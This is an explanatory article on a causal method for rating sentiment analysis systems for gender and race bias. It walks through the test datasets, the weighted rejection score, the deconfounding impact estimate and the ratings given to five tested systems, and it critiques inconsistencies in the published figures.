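# Rating sentiment analysis systems for bias with causal tests: the method of Srivastava, Lakkaraju and Valtorta

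## Why sentiment systems are tested for bias, and where the rating idea came from

A sentiment analysis system takes in a text, such as a sentence, review or tweet, and rates how positive or negative it is. The rating is a number, often between −1 and 1, or a label such as "positive". Some systems look words up in a list of emotional terms, some follow hand-written rules, and others learn from labelled examples. Companies use them to learn what customers think of a product or service, and the finance industry has tried methods ranging from word lists to neural networks. *The Sentiment Problem* (Venkit, Srinath and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 189 papers, describes sentiment analysis as an integral part of many systems that affect people's lives.

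Some sentiment analysis systems give a text a different score when only the gender or race of the person in it changes. In *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens*, Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta (2023), computer scientists at the University of South Carolina, describe a way to test for this from outside the system. Their method turns the results into a rating, usually from 1 (least biased) to 3 (most biased).

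Testing from outside matters because most people who use a sentiment analysis system did not build it. A developer typically picks one from a catalogue and sends text to it through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to call another. *Advances in Automatically Rating the Trustworthiness of Text Processing Services* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2023) calls this the black box setting. The developer can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but has neither the code nor the training data and must trust the seller's documentation. Developers often build the service into a product they sell, so any bias in the service reaches customers who may not know it is there.

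To check for bias, a tester can compare the scores a system gives to two sentences from Lakkaraju and colleagues, "I made this boy feel grim" and "I made this girl feel grim". The emotion word, "grim", is the same in both and should alone decide the score. Gender is a protected attribute, meaning a trait that should not change the score. If the scores differ, the difference can only come from "boy" and "girl", or from randomness in the system. Testers use many pairs because one pair can't show which.

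### The 2018 test of 219 systems

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), of the National Research Council Canada, ran the first such test on a large scale in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote eleven sentence templates. Seven have a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four have only the person slot, as in "I saw my mom in the market". Sixty expressions fill the person slot: forty first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans, and twenty pronouns and noun phrases in male and female pairs. Each of the seven emotional templates takes twenty emotion words, which makes 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences, and the four neutral templates add 240. These 8,640 sentences form the Equity Evaluation Corpus, from which the South Carolina group later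 took its templates.

The systems came from a competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1, in which teams wrote software to score the emotion in tweets. Fifty teams submitted 219 entries. Only 36 of these predicted valence, or how positive or negative a text is, which is what "sentiment" ordinarily means. The other 183 each predicted the strength of one emotion: anger, fear, joy or sadness. The organisers also had the teams score a second set of sentences "of unknown origin", and revealed its purpose only after the competition.

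For each entry, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores that differed by gender and 144 pairs that differed by race. They used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is too far from zero to be plausibly due to chance. They ran two tests on each of 219 entries, or 438 in total. At the usual 5% threshold, about 22 of those would show a significant difference by chance even if every system were fair. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to roughly 0.0001.

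Most entries failed even this strict test. The results for the 36 sentiment entries were as follows.

| Comparison | No significant difference | More positive for the first group | More positive for the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5 | 22 | 9 |
| African American and European American names | 3 | 4 | 29 |

On the single-emotion tasks about a quarter of the entries showed no significant gender difference, and between 11% and 24% showed none by race. Kiritchenko and Mohammad sum this up as more than 75% of systems scoring one gender or race higher than the other. (Lakkaraju and colleagues cite the result as "up to 75%", which turns a minimum into a maximum.)

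The differences were mostly small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap among entries with a significant difference was 0.03 or less, although the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34. Whether a consistent gap of 0.03 does any harm depends on how a company uses the score, and the study left that question open.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a gap. On the anger task, the entries with no significant gender difference had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, while the entries with a significant difference had gaps of 0.02 or less. In the first group, the differences varied widely from pair to pair and cancelled out. A t-test on averages detects a consistent difference, so an erratic system can pass it. Most of the entries that passed the gender test had done badly at scoring tweets, the competition's main task, which makes their apparent fairness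 less impressive.

The study did not establish where the bias came from. A simple baseline system trained only on the competition's own tweets also showed a slight bias, which suggests that the labelled data was one of several sources.

*Reducing Bias in Sentiment Analysis Models Through Causal Mediation Analysis* (Da and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence of bias against several queer identities in sentiment tools from Google, Amazon and IBM, and of age bias in many other systems. For *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues built a swapped-word corpus in four languages to test for gender bias and racial or migrant bias. They compared systems built with and without a pre-trained language model to find which biases come from that model.

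### A rating agency for AI services

A t-test result is of limited use to a developer choosing between services in a catalogue. Srivastava and Rossi, then both at IBM Research, proposed a rating system to help these developers in *Towards Composable Bias Rating of AI Services* (2018). Catalogues at the time listed a service's description and price but gave no indication of bias. Under the proposal, an agency independent of sellers and buyers would rate services using its own test data. Srivastava and colleagues later compared the idea to nutrition labels on packaged food, except that an outsider would issue the ratings, while food manufacturers label their own products.

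The agency first sends the service balanced data, such as text where half the pronouns are "he" and half are "she". If the output is skewed, the agency labels the service "biased" and stops testing. If the output is balanced, the agency sends skewed data. If the output is now skewed, the agency labels the service "data-sensitive biased", because it adds no bias of its own but passes on the bias in its input. If the output is still balanced, the service gets the best of the three labels, "unbiased compensating".

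Srivastava and Rossi tried this on two translation services, Google Translate and Yandex Translate. They generated short texts such as "He is a Nurse. She is a Optician", translated them from English into another language and back, and counted the pronouns in the results. The balanced data had equal numbers of "he" and "she", and the skewed data had nine of one pronoun for every one of the other. The trial used eight intermediate languages and took 1,920 translations. They used a chi-squared test, which compares counts, to decide whether an output resembled the balanced or the skewed pattern.

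Google Translate was rated "biased" when translating through Turkish or Italian, "unbiased compensating" through Hindi, and "data-sensitive" through the other five languages. Yandex Translate was rated "biased" through Hindi and "data-sensitive" through the other seven. Both services were rated "biased" overall because the overall rating is the worst of the individual ones.

The Hindi result shows a weakness in measuring bias by counting pronouns. Hindi has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so translating into Hindi loses the gender, and the software has to pick one when translating back. Both services made the nurse in the example above female and the optician male. Every pronoun in that output is wrong, but the count is unchanged because there is still one "he" and one "she". The only "unbiased compensating" label in the trial may therefore reflect lost information more than fairness.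 Srivastava and Rossi called their results preliminary and wanted more languages, other kinds of text and other statistical measures before anyone treated a rating as definitive.

They also worked out how labels combine when one service feeds another. If the second service compensates for bias, the chain does too, regardless of the first. If both are biased, the chain could get any of the three labels, so the agency has to run a new test on the pair. This matters for sentiment analysis because systems that handle several languages often translate a text before scoring it.

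### From translators to sentiment

Srivastava later moved to the University of South Carolina, where he advised Kausik Lakkaraju's doctoral work. Marco Valtorta, the third author of the sentiment method, chaired Lakkaraju's dissertation committee. The project first appeared in print as a one-page student abstract, *Why is My System Biased?* (Lakkaraju, 2022), at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Oxford. The abstract proposed to study bias in systems such as sentiment analysers and facial recognition by establishing causal relationships and then assigning ratings.

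The full method followed as a preprint, *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens*, on 4 February 2023. The journal version appeared in 2024 in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* (DOI 10.1109/TTS.2024.3375519). The scores and ratings given below for the method are from the preprint, and the journal's may differ in places. The preprint runs its statistical tests at confidence levels of 95%, 70% and 60%. The slides for Lakkaraju's dissertation defence, *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens* (2026), cite the journal article but give 95%, 75% and 60%. The change from 70% to 75% could be a revision or a slip.

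The researchers themselves say that their earlier ratings lacked a causal basis. Lakkaraju describes the work on translators, and a similar scheme for chatbots, as "statistical approaches". Srivastava and colleagues say those ratings are useful for the individual systems but "do not generalize". Lakkaraju and colleagues list a causal interpretation of the rating, in place of "an arbitrary label", among the new method's contributions. The criticism has some force, because the 2018 labels show that proportions in the output differed from those in the input, but not which feature of the input caused the difference.

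### Causal diagrams and confounders

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Its main use is to show where simply comparing averages would mislead.

In a hypothetical class of 100 pupils, half are strong and half are struggling, and private tutoring raises any pupil's exam mark by 5 points. Strong pupils score 80 without tutoring and 85 with it, while struggling pupils score 50 without it and 55 with it. Struggling pupils are more likely to sign up, so 40 of them have a tutor, compared with 10 of the strong pupils. The tutored pupils average 61 and the untutored pupils average 74. Anyone who compared only those averages would conclude that tutoring lowers a pupil's mark by 13 points.

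Ability is the confounder here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause (tutoring) and the effect (the mark). In the diagram, it has an arrow to each. The path from tutoring back to ability and then forward to the mark is called a backdoor path, and it creates a link between tutoring and marks that is not caused by the tutoring.

Backdoor adjustment, a formula from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, removes the distortion. It takes the average for each kind of pupil separately, then weights those averages by each kind's share of the whole class, here half and half. The adjusted averages are 70 for tutored pupils and 65 for untutored pupils, which gives the true gain of 5 points. The correction works only for recorded confounders. Testers of sentiment systems can meet this requirement because they write the sentences themselves and know which gender and race each one is meant to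 convey.

In Lakkaraju and colleagues' diagram of sentiment analysis, an arrow runs from the emotion word to the score, the only influence that should exist. Arrows from gender and race to the score represent bias, and the tests check whether a given system has them. A dotted arrow from gender and race to the emotion word represents a feature of the text collection. If most sentences about men contain "happy" and most sentences about women contain "grim", then gender is a confounder. A system that ignored emotion words and scored men higher would then appear, in a comparison of average scores, to respond to the word "happy".

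Backdoor adjustment removes the influence of the dotted arrow. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove any direct effect of gender on the score, so a system that favours men still favours them afterwards. Because real text may or may not have the dotted arrow, they wrote their test sentences in four groups, two with it and two without.

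## How the test sentences and the two bias scores work

In the causal diagram, the tester controls only the dotted arrow from gender and race to the emotion word. The tester creates this arrow by pairing happy words with some groups more often than with others. The other arrows, from gender, race and the emotion word to the score, depend on the system under test.

Neither bias score measures whether the system responds correctly to emotion words. A program that returned 0.5 for every text would get a perfect result on both, so a good result is not evidence of accuracy.

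### The sixteen datasets

*Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens* uses four sentence templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus to produce sentences such as "I made this boy feel grim" and "Torrance feels grim". The emotion words are "grim" and "depressing", which are negative, and "happy" and "glad", which are positive. The person in each sentence is male, female or of unspecified gender. When the test also covers race, first names indicate it, such as Adam for a European American and Alonzo for an African American.

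A name is a weaker signal of gender than a noun like "boy". The follow-up study *The Effect of Human v/s Synthetic Test Data and Round-tripping on Assessment* (Lakkaraju, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives Torrance as an example of a female name, although it is more often a man's. If a tester assigns a name to the wrong gender, the two groups are mixed, and a real gap between men and women looks smaller than it is.

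The sentences form 16 datasets in four groups.

| Group | What varies besides the emotion word | Pairing of people with emotion words | Datasets | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gender | Even | 5 | Weighted rejection score |
| 2 | Gender | Skewed | 3 | Deconfounding impact estimate |
| 3 | Gender and race | Even | 5 | Weighted rejection score |
| 4 | Gender and race | Skewed | 3 | Deconfounding impact estimate |

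Even pairing means every kind of person appears with every emotion word equally often. In a skewed dataset, 90% of the sentences about men might contain a positive word, and 10% of those about women.

Datasets within a group differ in their emotion words. Groups 1 and 3 each have one dataset with only "grim", one with only "happy", and three that mix two or three words. Groups 2 and 4 have only the three mixtures, because a skew needs at least one negative and one positive word.

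The single-word datasets show a kind of bias that can cancel out in the mixtures. Suppose a system scores women 0.2 higher than men in "happy" sentences and 0.2 lower in "grim" sentences. Men and women then have the same average score in an even mixture of the two words, but each single-word dataset shows a gap of 0.2.

### The weighted rejection score

If sentences about women get a lower average score than sentences about men in ordinary text, the system may give lower scores because of gender, or the sentences about women may contain sadder words. Even pairing rules out the second explanation by using exactly the same emotion words for women and men. Comparing the average scores then measures the causal effect of gender, so no backdoor adjustment is needed. Medical researchers rely on the same reasoning when they compare average outcomes in a randomised trial.

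For each pair of groups, such as men and women, the tester computes a t-value:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / (√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) + 0.0001)

Mean₁ and mean₂ are the two groups' average sentiment scores, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, which measure how spread out the scores are within each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. The added 0.0001 prevents division by zero when the scores don't vary within either group. The sign of t shows which group scored higher, and its size shows how strong the evidence of a difference is.

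The tester then compares t with a cut-off at three confidence levels: 95%, 70% and 60%. In large samples the usual cut-offs are about 1.96, 1.04 and 0.84, in either direction. A t-value beyond the cut-off is a rejection, meaning that the tester rejects the assumption that the two groups have the same average. Rejections at the three levels have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the weighted rejection score is their sum:

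weighted rejection score = 1 × (rejections at 95%) + 0.8 × (rejections at 70%) + 0.6 × (rejections at 60%)

A t-value of 3 passes all three cut-offs and adds 2.4 to the score. A t-value of 1.5 adds 1.4, and one of 0.9 adds 0.6. Three gender values give three pairs to compare in each dataset, so group 1 has 15 comparisons and a maximum score of 36. In group 3 the tester compares people by gender, by race, and by the two combined, so African American men, for instance, form their own category.

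#### Small gaps can count as much as large ones

The weighted rejection score counts rejections but ignores the size of the gap behind each one. Suppose a dataset has a single emotion word, and a system gives every sentence about a man 0.50 and every sentence about a woman 0.55. The scores do not vary within either group, so the square root is zero and t = 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500. A system that gives men −1 and women +1, the widest possible gap on that scale, gets t = 2 / 0.0001 = 20,000. Both t-values are far beyond every cut-off, so 2.4 is added to each system's score.

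In a mixed dataset, the 0.05 gap may not count at all. Suppose the system scores "happy" sentences around 0.8 and "grim" sentences around −0.8, and still adds 0.05 for women. The emotion words now make scores vary widely within each gender, which makes the denominator large. The gap would pass the 95% cut-off only with almost 2,000 sentences per gender. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 2018 paired test avoided this problem by cancelling out the effect of the emotion word.

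#### How much of the score is chance

The looser confidence levels let in many chance rejections: 30% of comparisons at the 70% level and 40% at the 60% level, against 5% at the 95% level. An unbiased system would therefore average

0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.53

per comparison, or about 8 points over the 15 comparisons in group 1.

This applies only to noisy systems, whose scores vary from one person to another for reasons unrelated to gender or race. Some systems look words up in a list. If the list has no entries for names or words like "boy", all groups get identical averages and t is exactly zero. But a neural network may score "my sister" and "this girl" slightly differently for reasons unrelated to gender, and chance can then produce rejections.

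However, the printed results do not match the stated confidence levels. In one table, *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens* does not count a t-value of 1.21 as a rejection, although it exceeds the usual cut-offs for both 70% and 60%. The pattern of rejections fits stricter levels of roughly 97.5%, 85% and 80%. This could have happened if someone halved the error rates of 5%, 30% and 40% to allow for differences in both directions, then used a table of cut-offs that already included this adjustment.

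The weights have a similar mismatch. Ten comparisons with rejections at all three levels should score 24, but the printed total is 23, which fits weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6.

With the stricter levels and the 0.7 weight, chance would contribute about 0.25 per comparison. The researchers included a system that returns random numbers, and its average over 190 comparisons is 0.27. The comparisons overlap, so they are not independent, but 0.27 is much closer to 0.25 than to 0.53. The published scores therefore contain less chance variation than the description of the method implies. Anyone who follows that description exactly will tend to get higher scores for noisy systems than the published ones.

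### The deconfounding impact estimate

In groups 2 and 4, a gap between the averages for men and women could come from the system or from the skewed emotion words, so the t-test no longer isolates the effect of gender. The tester instead asks how much the skew distorts the apparent effect of the emotion word. This takes two averages for each kind of word, one before backdoor adjustment and one after. The adjusted average is

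E[S | do(W = w)] = Σ_z E[S | W = w, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

S is the sentiment score, W is the emotion word and Z is the gender, or the combination of gender and race. E stands for an average, P for a proportion, and Σ_z for a sum over all values of Z. The notation do(W = w) means that the experimenter sets the word to w, rather than selecting sentences that already contain it.

The formula weights each gender by its share of the whole dataset, as in the tutoring example. The unadjusted average, E[S | W = w], weights each gender by its share of the sentences with that word. If a system ignores gender, its average score for a given word is the same for every gender, so the weights don't affect the result. Apart from noise, the two averages can differ only when the data is skewed and the system also responds to gender.

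The deconfounding impact estimate is the difference as a percentage of the unadjusted average:

deconfounding impact estimate = 100 × |E[S | do(W = w)] − E[S | W = w]| / |E[S | W = w]|

#### A worked example

A hypothetical dataset has 300 sentences, 100 for each gender value. The system under test gives +1 to every sentence about a woman and −1 to every other sentence, whatever the emotion word.

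| | Men | Women | Unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a negative word | 10 | 90 | 50 | 150 |
| Sentences with a positive word | 90 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Score the system gives | −1 | +1 | −1 | |

Of the 150 sentences with a negative word, 90 score +1 and 60 score −1, so the average is 30/150 = 0.20. Of the 150 with a positive word, 10 score +1 and 140 score −1, so the average is −0.87. The system therefore appears to respond to emotion words backwards, scoring sentences with words like "grim" higher on average than sentences with words like "happy".

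Backdoor adjustment gives each gender a weight of one third. For both kinds of word, the average becomes (−1 + 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. The apparent effect of the emotion word disappears, as it should, because this system ignores emotion words.

Each average has moved by 0.53. As a percentage of the unadjusted average, that is 0.53/0.20 = 267% for negative words and 0.53/0.87 = 62% for positive words.

#### The percentage depends on the scale

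Now suppose the same system reports its results on a scale from 0 to 1, so that women get 1 and everyone else gets 0. The unadjusted averages are now 0.60 for negative words and 0.07 for positive words, and the adjusted average is 0.33 for both. The estimates become 44% for negative words and 400% for positive words. The larger distortion has moved from negative to positive words only because the units changed.

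This happens because the calculation divides the shift by the unadjusted average, so even a small shift becomes a very large percentage when that average is close to zero. Percentage changes make sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as weight or price, but zero on a sentiment scale is set by convention.

The problem remains when every system uses the same scale, as the five in the published test do. Suppose two systems both add 0.2 for women. Before that addition, the first scores negative words at −0.8, and the second, which responds only weakly to emotion words, scores them at −0.1. On the 300 sentences above, adjustment moves the average for negative words by 0.05 in both systems. The first system's unadjusted average is −0.68, which gives an estimate of 8%. The second system's is 0.02, which gives 267%. The estimates differ because the systems respond differently to emotion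 words, even though their gender bias is the same.

A milder skew can also produce a larger estimate. The table below shows the results for negative words from the system in the worked example, on its original scale, for datasets with different skews. With an 80/20 skew, 80% of the sentences about women and 20% of those about men contain a negative word.

| Skew | Average before adjustment | Average after | Shift | Estimate |
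|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.20 | −0.33 | 0.53 | 267% |
| 80/20 | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.40 | 600% |
| 75/25 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | Undefined |
| 60/40 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.13 | 67% |

As the skew weakens, the shift shrinks steadily, as it should, but the estimate rises, becomes undefined and then falls. Dividing the shift by the width of the scale would avoid this problem. In the worked example, the result is 27% on either scale (0.53 out of 2, or 0.27 out of 1).

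The system that returns random numbers shows the same weakness in practice. Its scores are unrelated to gender, yet Lakkaraju's July 2025 slides list an estimate of 71% for it in group 2. A random system's averages tend to be near zero, so chance differences become large percentages.

Some of the printed averages have a separate problem. For a system built on the language model DistilBERT, *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens* gives an unadjusted average of −1 and an adjusted average of −0.26. The lowest possible score is −1, so an average of −1 means that every sentence with that kind of word scored −1, whoever was in it. Any weighted average of those scores is also −1, so the backdoor formula can't produce −0.26, and the correct estimate here would be 0%.

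### Assumptions, and the alternative of propensity scores

Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta assume that gender and race are the only confounders and that there are no mediators. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For example, if a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator.

For test sentences, the assumption about confounders requires some care with the templates. If "grim" appeared mostly in one template and "happy" in another, the template could be a confounder too. Unrecorded confounders are a more serious possibility in text that other people wrote. In 2025, Lakkaraju planned to add a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden bias would have to be to overturn a finding.

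The assumption about mediators holds for the effect of the emotion word on the score, but not for the effect of gender in groups 2 and 4. In those groups, the emotion word is a mediator because gender influences it and it influences the score. This is another way to see why a plain comparison of men and women would mislead there.

The researchers also compare backdoor adjustment with propensity scores, another common way to handle confounding. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) defines a propensity score as the probability of receiving a treatment, given a person's background variables. In the sentiment test, the treatment is the emotion word and the background variable is gender. In the worked example, the propensity score for a negative word is 0.1 for men, 0.9 for women and 0.5 for people of unspecified gender.

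One way to use propensity scores is to weight each sentence by 1 divided by its score. The 10 negative sentences about men then count 10 times each, the 90 about women 1.11 times each, and the 50 about people of unspecified gender twice each. Each gender has a total weight of 100, and the weighted average is −0.33, the same as with the backdoor formula.

Propensity scores are most useful when there are many background variables, because they reduce all of them to one number. But researchers usually have to estimate the scores, and according to the survey, a slight error in the model used to estimate them can cause a dramatic error in the result. Testers who write their own sentences know the true proportions and have only one or two confounders, so they can use the simpler backdoor formula without losing anything.

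In slides from July 2025, Lakkaraju changed the calculation of the deconfounding impact estimate to use propensity score matching, which compares treated and untreated cases with similar propensity scores. The new version starts from the effect of switching from one emotion word to another, whereas the original started from the average for a single word. In the worked example, switching from a negative to a positive word appears to change the score by −1.07 before adjustment and by 0 after it. On the 0-to-1 scale, the figures are −0.53 and 0. The adjustment removes 100% of the unadjusted effect on both scales, so a percentage defined this way would not depend on the units. It could still become very large for a system that barely responds to emotion words, because the unadjusted effect would then be close to zero.

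## How scores become ratings, and what the five tested systems received

A developer can't tell whether a weighted rejection score of 2.6 is good or bad, so Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta convert raw scores into levels. In *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens*, they do this separately for each group of datasets and then average the results.

### The rating procedure

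Each system needs one raw score per group. The weighted rejection score is already a total over the group's five datasets. The deconfounding impact estimate has six values per group, one for each combination of the three datasets and two kinds of word. The tester keeps the largest of the six, so the rating reflects the system's worst result.

The tester then sorts the systems from the lowest raw score to the highest and cuts the list into L parts, where L is the number of rating levels the user wants. Systems in the first part get a rating of 1, those in the next part get 2, and so on. With five systems and three levels, the first two parts hold two systems each and the third holds one. In group 1, for example, the sorted scores are 0, 0, 0.6, 1.9 and 23 when each system keeps its original output, and the ratings are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The rating depends only on a system's position in the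 list, so the system with 1.9 would still get a 2 if its score were 22.

The user can choose any L, although the researchers advise against going much above seven, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on how much information people can handle at once. (One sentence in the preprint describes 1 as the worst rating and 3 as the best, but the algorithm and the tables have it the other way round.)

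The overall rating is the average of the six group ratings, rounded to a whole number. Three of the six come from Group 3: one for gender, one for race and one for the two combined. The weighted rejection score therefore determines four of the group ratings, and the deconfounding impact estimate determines the other two.

If the unadjusted average is zero, the estimate is undefined and the system gets the worst rating, which the researchers consider the safe choice. They did not apply this rule consistently. With discretized output, explained below, TextBlob and DistilBERT average exactly 0 on negative words both before and after adjustment. The rule would have given both systems a 3, but the researchers entered an estimate of 0 and gave them a 1, which is sensible because adjustment did not change the average.

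A system tested alone can't be ranked against others, so it gets a 1 (unbiased) if its raw score is exactly 0 and an L (biased) otherwise. An unbiased system with noisy scores is therefore likely to be labeled biased, because a single rejection is enough. Even at the stricter cut-offs that fit the printed results, such a system has about a 20% chance of a rejection in each comparison. If the 15 comparisons in group 1 were independent, it would have a 96% chance of at least one rejection. The comparisons overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

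### The five systems

TextBlob, a free software library, is the only ready-made sentiment tool of the five. It looks words up in a list and returns a score from −1 to 1.

The researchers trained two neural networks themselves. One uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a text word by word and keep a memory of earlier words. Its design follows a description from SemEval-2018, the competition whose entries Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested. It sorts texts into seven classes, to which the researchers assigned evenly spaced scores from −1 to 1. The other is DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. It returns a label and a number between 0 and 1, and the researchers made the number negative when the label was negative.

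The last two systems are reference points that show what extreme bias and pure noise look like in the results. One is the system from the worked example above, which gives +1 only to sentences about women. The other returns a random number between −1 and 1. None of the five is a commercial service sold through an API, although such services motivated the method.

The researchers rated the systems twice, once on their original output and once on discretized output, meaning scores reduced to a few categories such as "positive" and "negative". The printed averages fit a discretized scale on which negative is 0 and positive is 1. The system that favours women has only two possible scores, so its results are the same in both ratings.

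### The published ratings

The table shows the overall ratings with three levels. The figures in brackets are the averages of the six group ratings before rounding.

| System | Original output | Discretized output |
|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 1 (1.33) | 1 (1.00) |
| DistilBERT | 1 (1.33) | 1 (1.00) |
| GRU network | 1 (1.17) | 2 (2.17) |
| Random | 2 (1.67) | 2 (2.00) |
| Favours women | 3 (3.00) | 3 (3.00) |

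The next table gives raw scores for three of the groups, with the group rating in brackets. The scores are weighted rejection scores for group 1 and deconfounding impact estimates, in per cent, for groups 2 and 4.

| System | Group 1, original | Group 1, discretized | Group 2, original | Group 2, discretized | Group 4, original | Group 4, discretized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 76 (2) | 0 (1) | 78 (2) | 0 (1) |
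| DistilBERT | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 84 (2) | 0 (1) | 80 (2) | 0 (1) |
| GRU network | 0.6 (2) | 2.6 (2) | 42.9 (1) | Undefined (3) | 28.6 (1) | Undefined (3) |
| Random | 1.9 (2) | 0.6 (2) | 71.4 (1) | 10.9 (2) | 45 (1) | 7.4 (2) |
| Favours women | 23 (3) | 23 (3) | 128.5 (3) | 128.5 (3) | 105.4 (3) | 105.4 (3) |

Only the GRU network's overall rating differs between the two halves of the test. Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta conclude that discretizing makes it more biased and that their method can detect this. (Their sentence on the subject swaps the two ratings, but the tables are clear.)

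The GRU network has the best average of all on original output, although it classifies sentiment poorly. In group 2, it gave sentences with positive words a slightly negative average score, between −0.15 and −0.07. Its discretized scores were positive for fewer than half of these sentences.

The GRU network's rejection scores are also no higher than chance would explain. A noisy but unbiased system would get about 0.25 per comparison, the rate worked out earlier from the printed results, or nearly 4 points over the 15 comparisons in group 1. The GRU network got 0.6 with original output and 2.6 with discretized output. The 2.6 comes from two comparisons, both between men and people of unspecified gender. None of its comparisons between men and women passed even the loosest cut-off. In group 3, which also has 15 comparisons, its highest score is 3.8. Its rating of 2 in group 1 reflects its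 place in the middle of the list and is not evidence of bias.

#### A racial bias rating caused by gender

The system that favours women ignores race, yet it scores 23 in the race comparison of group 3 and gets a rating of 3. The tester compares three categories: people with European American names, people with African American names, and people whose race is not given. About half the named people are women, so this system's scores average around 0 for each set of names. The people whose race is not given have no gender given either, so they all get −1, and the gap between them and the named people comes entirely from gender.

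*The Effect of Human v/s Synthetic Test Data and Round-tripping* (Lakkaraju, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the t-values for a translated version of the same test. This system's t-value is 0 in every dataset when comparing the two sets of names, but ranges from 2.64 to 4.80 when comparing either set with the people of unspecified race.

This undermines the preprint's advice to compare the ratings for groups 1 and 2 with those for groups 3 and 4 to see whether gender or racial bias is more prominent. The system that favours women is rated 3 for every group, which would suggest equal amounts of both. Comparing only the two sets of names would give the right answer.

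### How the other systems affect a rating

The follow-up study added a set of human labels for the test sentences as a sixth "system". This changed DistilBERT's rating in group 2 from 2 to 3, although its raw score stayed at 84. The human labels scored 83, just below DistilBERT, and the six entries were split into three pairs in order of score. That put DistilBERT in the last pair, with the system that favours women.

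The GRU network's rating in group 1 went from 2 to 1, although its score stayed at 0.6. The new ratings fit a different way of splitting the list, in which tied scores count only once. The distinct scores in group 1 are 0, 0.6, 1.9 and 23, and splitting these into three parts puts 0 and 0.6 together. This would have happened with the original five systems too, so the human labels did not cause the change. Both papers describe the procedure the same way, so a reader would not know that the calculation had changed.

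Removing systems can matter even more. If a catalogue offered only TextBlob, DistilBERT and the GRU network, their group 1 scores with original output would be 0, 0 and 0.6, out of a maximum of 36. The original way of splitting would give the GRU network a 3, the worst rating, because of a single rejection at the loosest confidence level.

Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta write that the levels can also serve as an absolute scale, such as low, medium and high, for comparing systems as new ones appear and old ones disappear. Their procedure doesn't provide such a scale, because the boundaries between levels move whenever the list of systems changes. An absolute scale would need boundaries fixed in advance, for example a rating of 3 for any weighted rejection score above 10.

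### The error in the adjusted averages

In group 2 with original output, DistilBERT's estimate of 84% is worse than the random system's 71%. The 84% comes from adjusted averages that the backdoor formula can't produce. DistilBERT's scores for these sentences average −1 for negative words and +1 for positive words, to two decimal places, so they depend only on the emotion word. If every gender gets the same score s, the formula gives Σ_z s × P(Z = z) = s, and the estimate must be 0. But the printed adjusted averages range from −0.26 to −0.16 for negative words and from 0.76 to 0.88 for positive words.

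Other printed results also point to an error. DistilBERT's original output is already −1 or +1, so discretizing does little more than relabel −1 as 0. Relabeling can't remove a real distortion, but the estimate falls from 84% to 0%. TextBlob's 76% comes only from the dataset with "grim" and "happy". In the other two datasets, its averages are the same before and after adjustment, as they should be for a system that looks words up in a list.

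The same error affects the human labels. They average exactly −1 and +1, so their deconfounding impact estimate must also be 0, but for one dataset the follow-up study reports an estimate of 83% and adjusted averages of −0.17 and 0.88, close to DistilBERT's −0.16 and 0.88. The follow-up study concludes that the human labels show some "confounding bias", its name for what the estimate is meant to detect, but the error accounts for all of this apparent bias.

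#### Possible causes

One possible cause is empty cells. A small dataset with a 90/10 skew may have no sentences that combine a certain gender with a certain kind of word. This happened in two of the three group 2 datasets, where the system that favours women has an average of exactly −1 for positive words, which means that none of those sentences is about a woman. If the software counted a missing average as 0, that would pull the adjusted average towards 0.

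But this can't be the full explanation, which remains unknown. The three gender values are equally common, so one empty cell would move an average of −1 only to −0.67, far from −0.16. Empty cells would also have affected every system tested on the same dataset, but the GRU network's average for negative words in the "grim" and "happy" dataset hardly moves, from −0.42 to −0.43.

The follow-up study reprints DistilBERT's averages of 84% and 80% without a correction. Lakkaraju, Gupta and colleagues (2023) presented that study at a conference in November 2023, and their slides don't correct the averages either. The slides link to a code repository, and the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms lists another from the same group, *ai4society / sentiment-rating*. The most direct way to find the fault would be to rerun the adjustment on the original sentences and check for empty cells.

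#### Errors that leave the order unchanged

The adjusted averages for the system that favours women are also wrong. In group 2 they should be −0.33 for both kinds of word, as in the worked example, but the printed values are −0.08 for "grim" and −0.24 for "happy". Using −0.33 with the printed unadjusted averages would raise the system's highest estimate to about 338%.

Its group 2 score should be 134.7%, even with the printed averages. The researchers reported 128.5% because they overlooked the larger figure when they took the maximum. Its group 1 score would be 24 under the stated weights. It comes last in both groups with or without these corrections.

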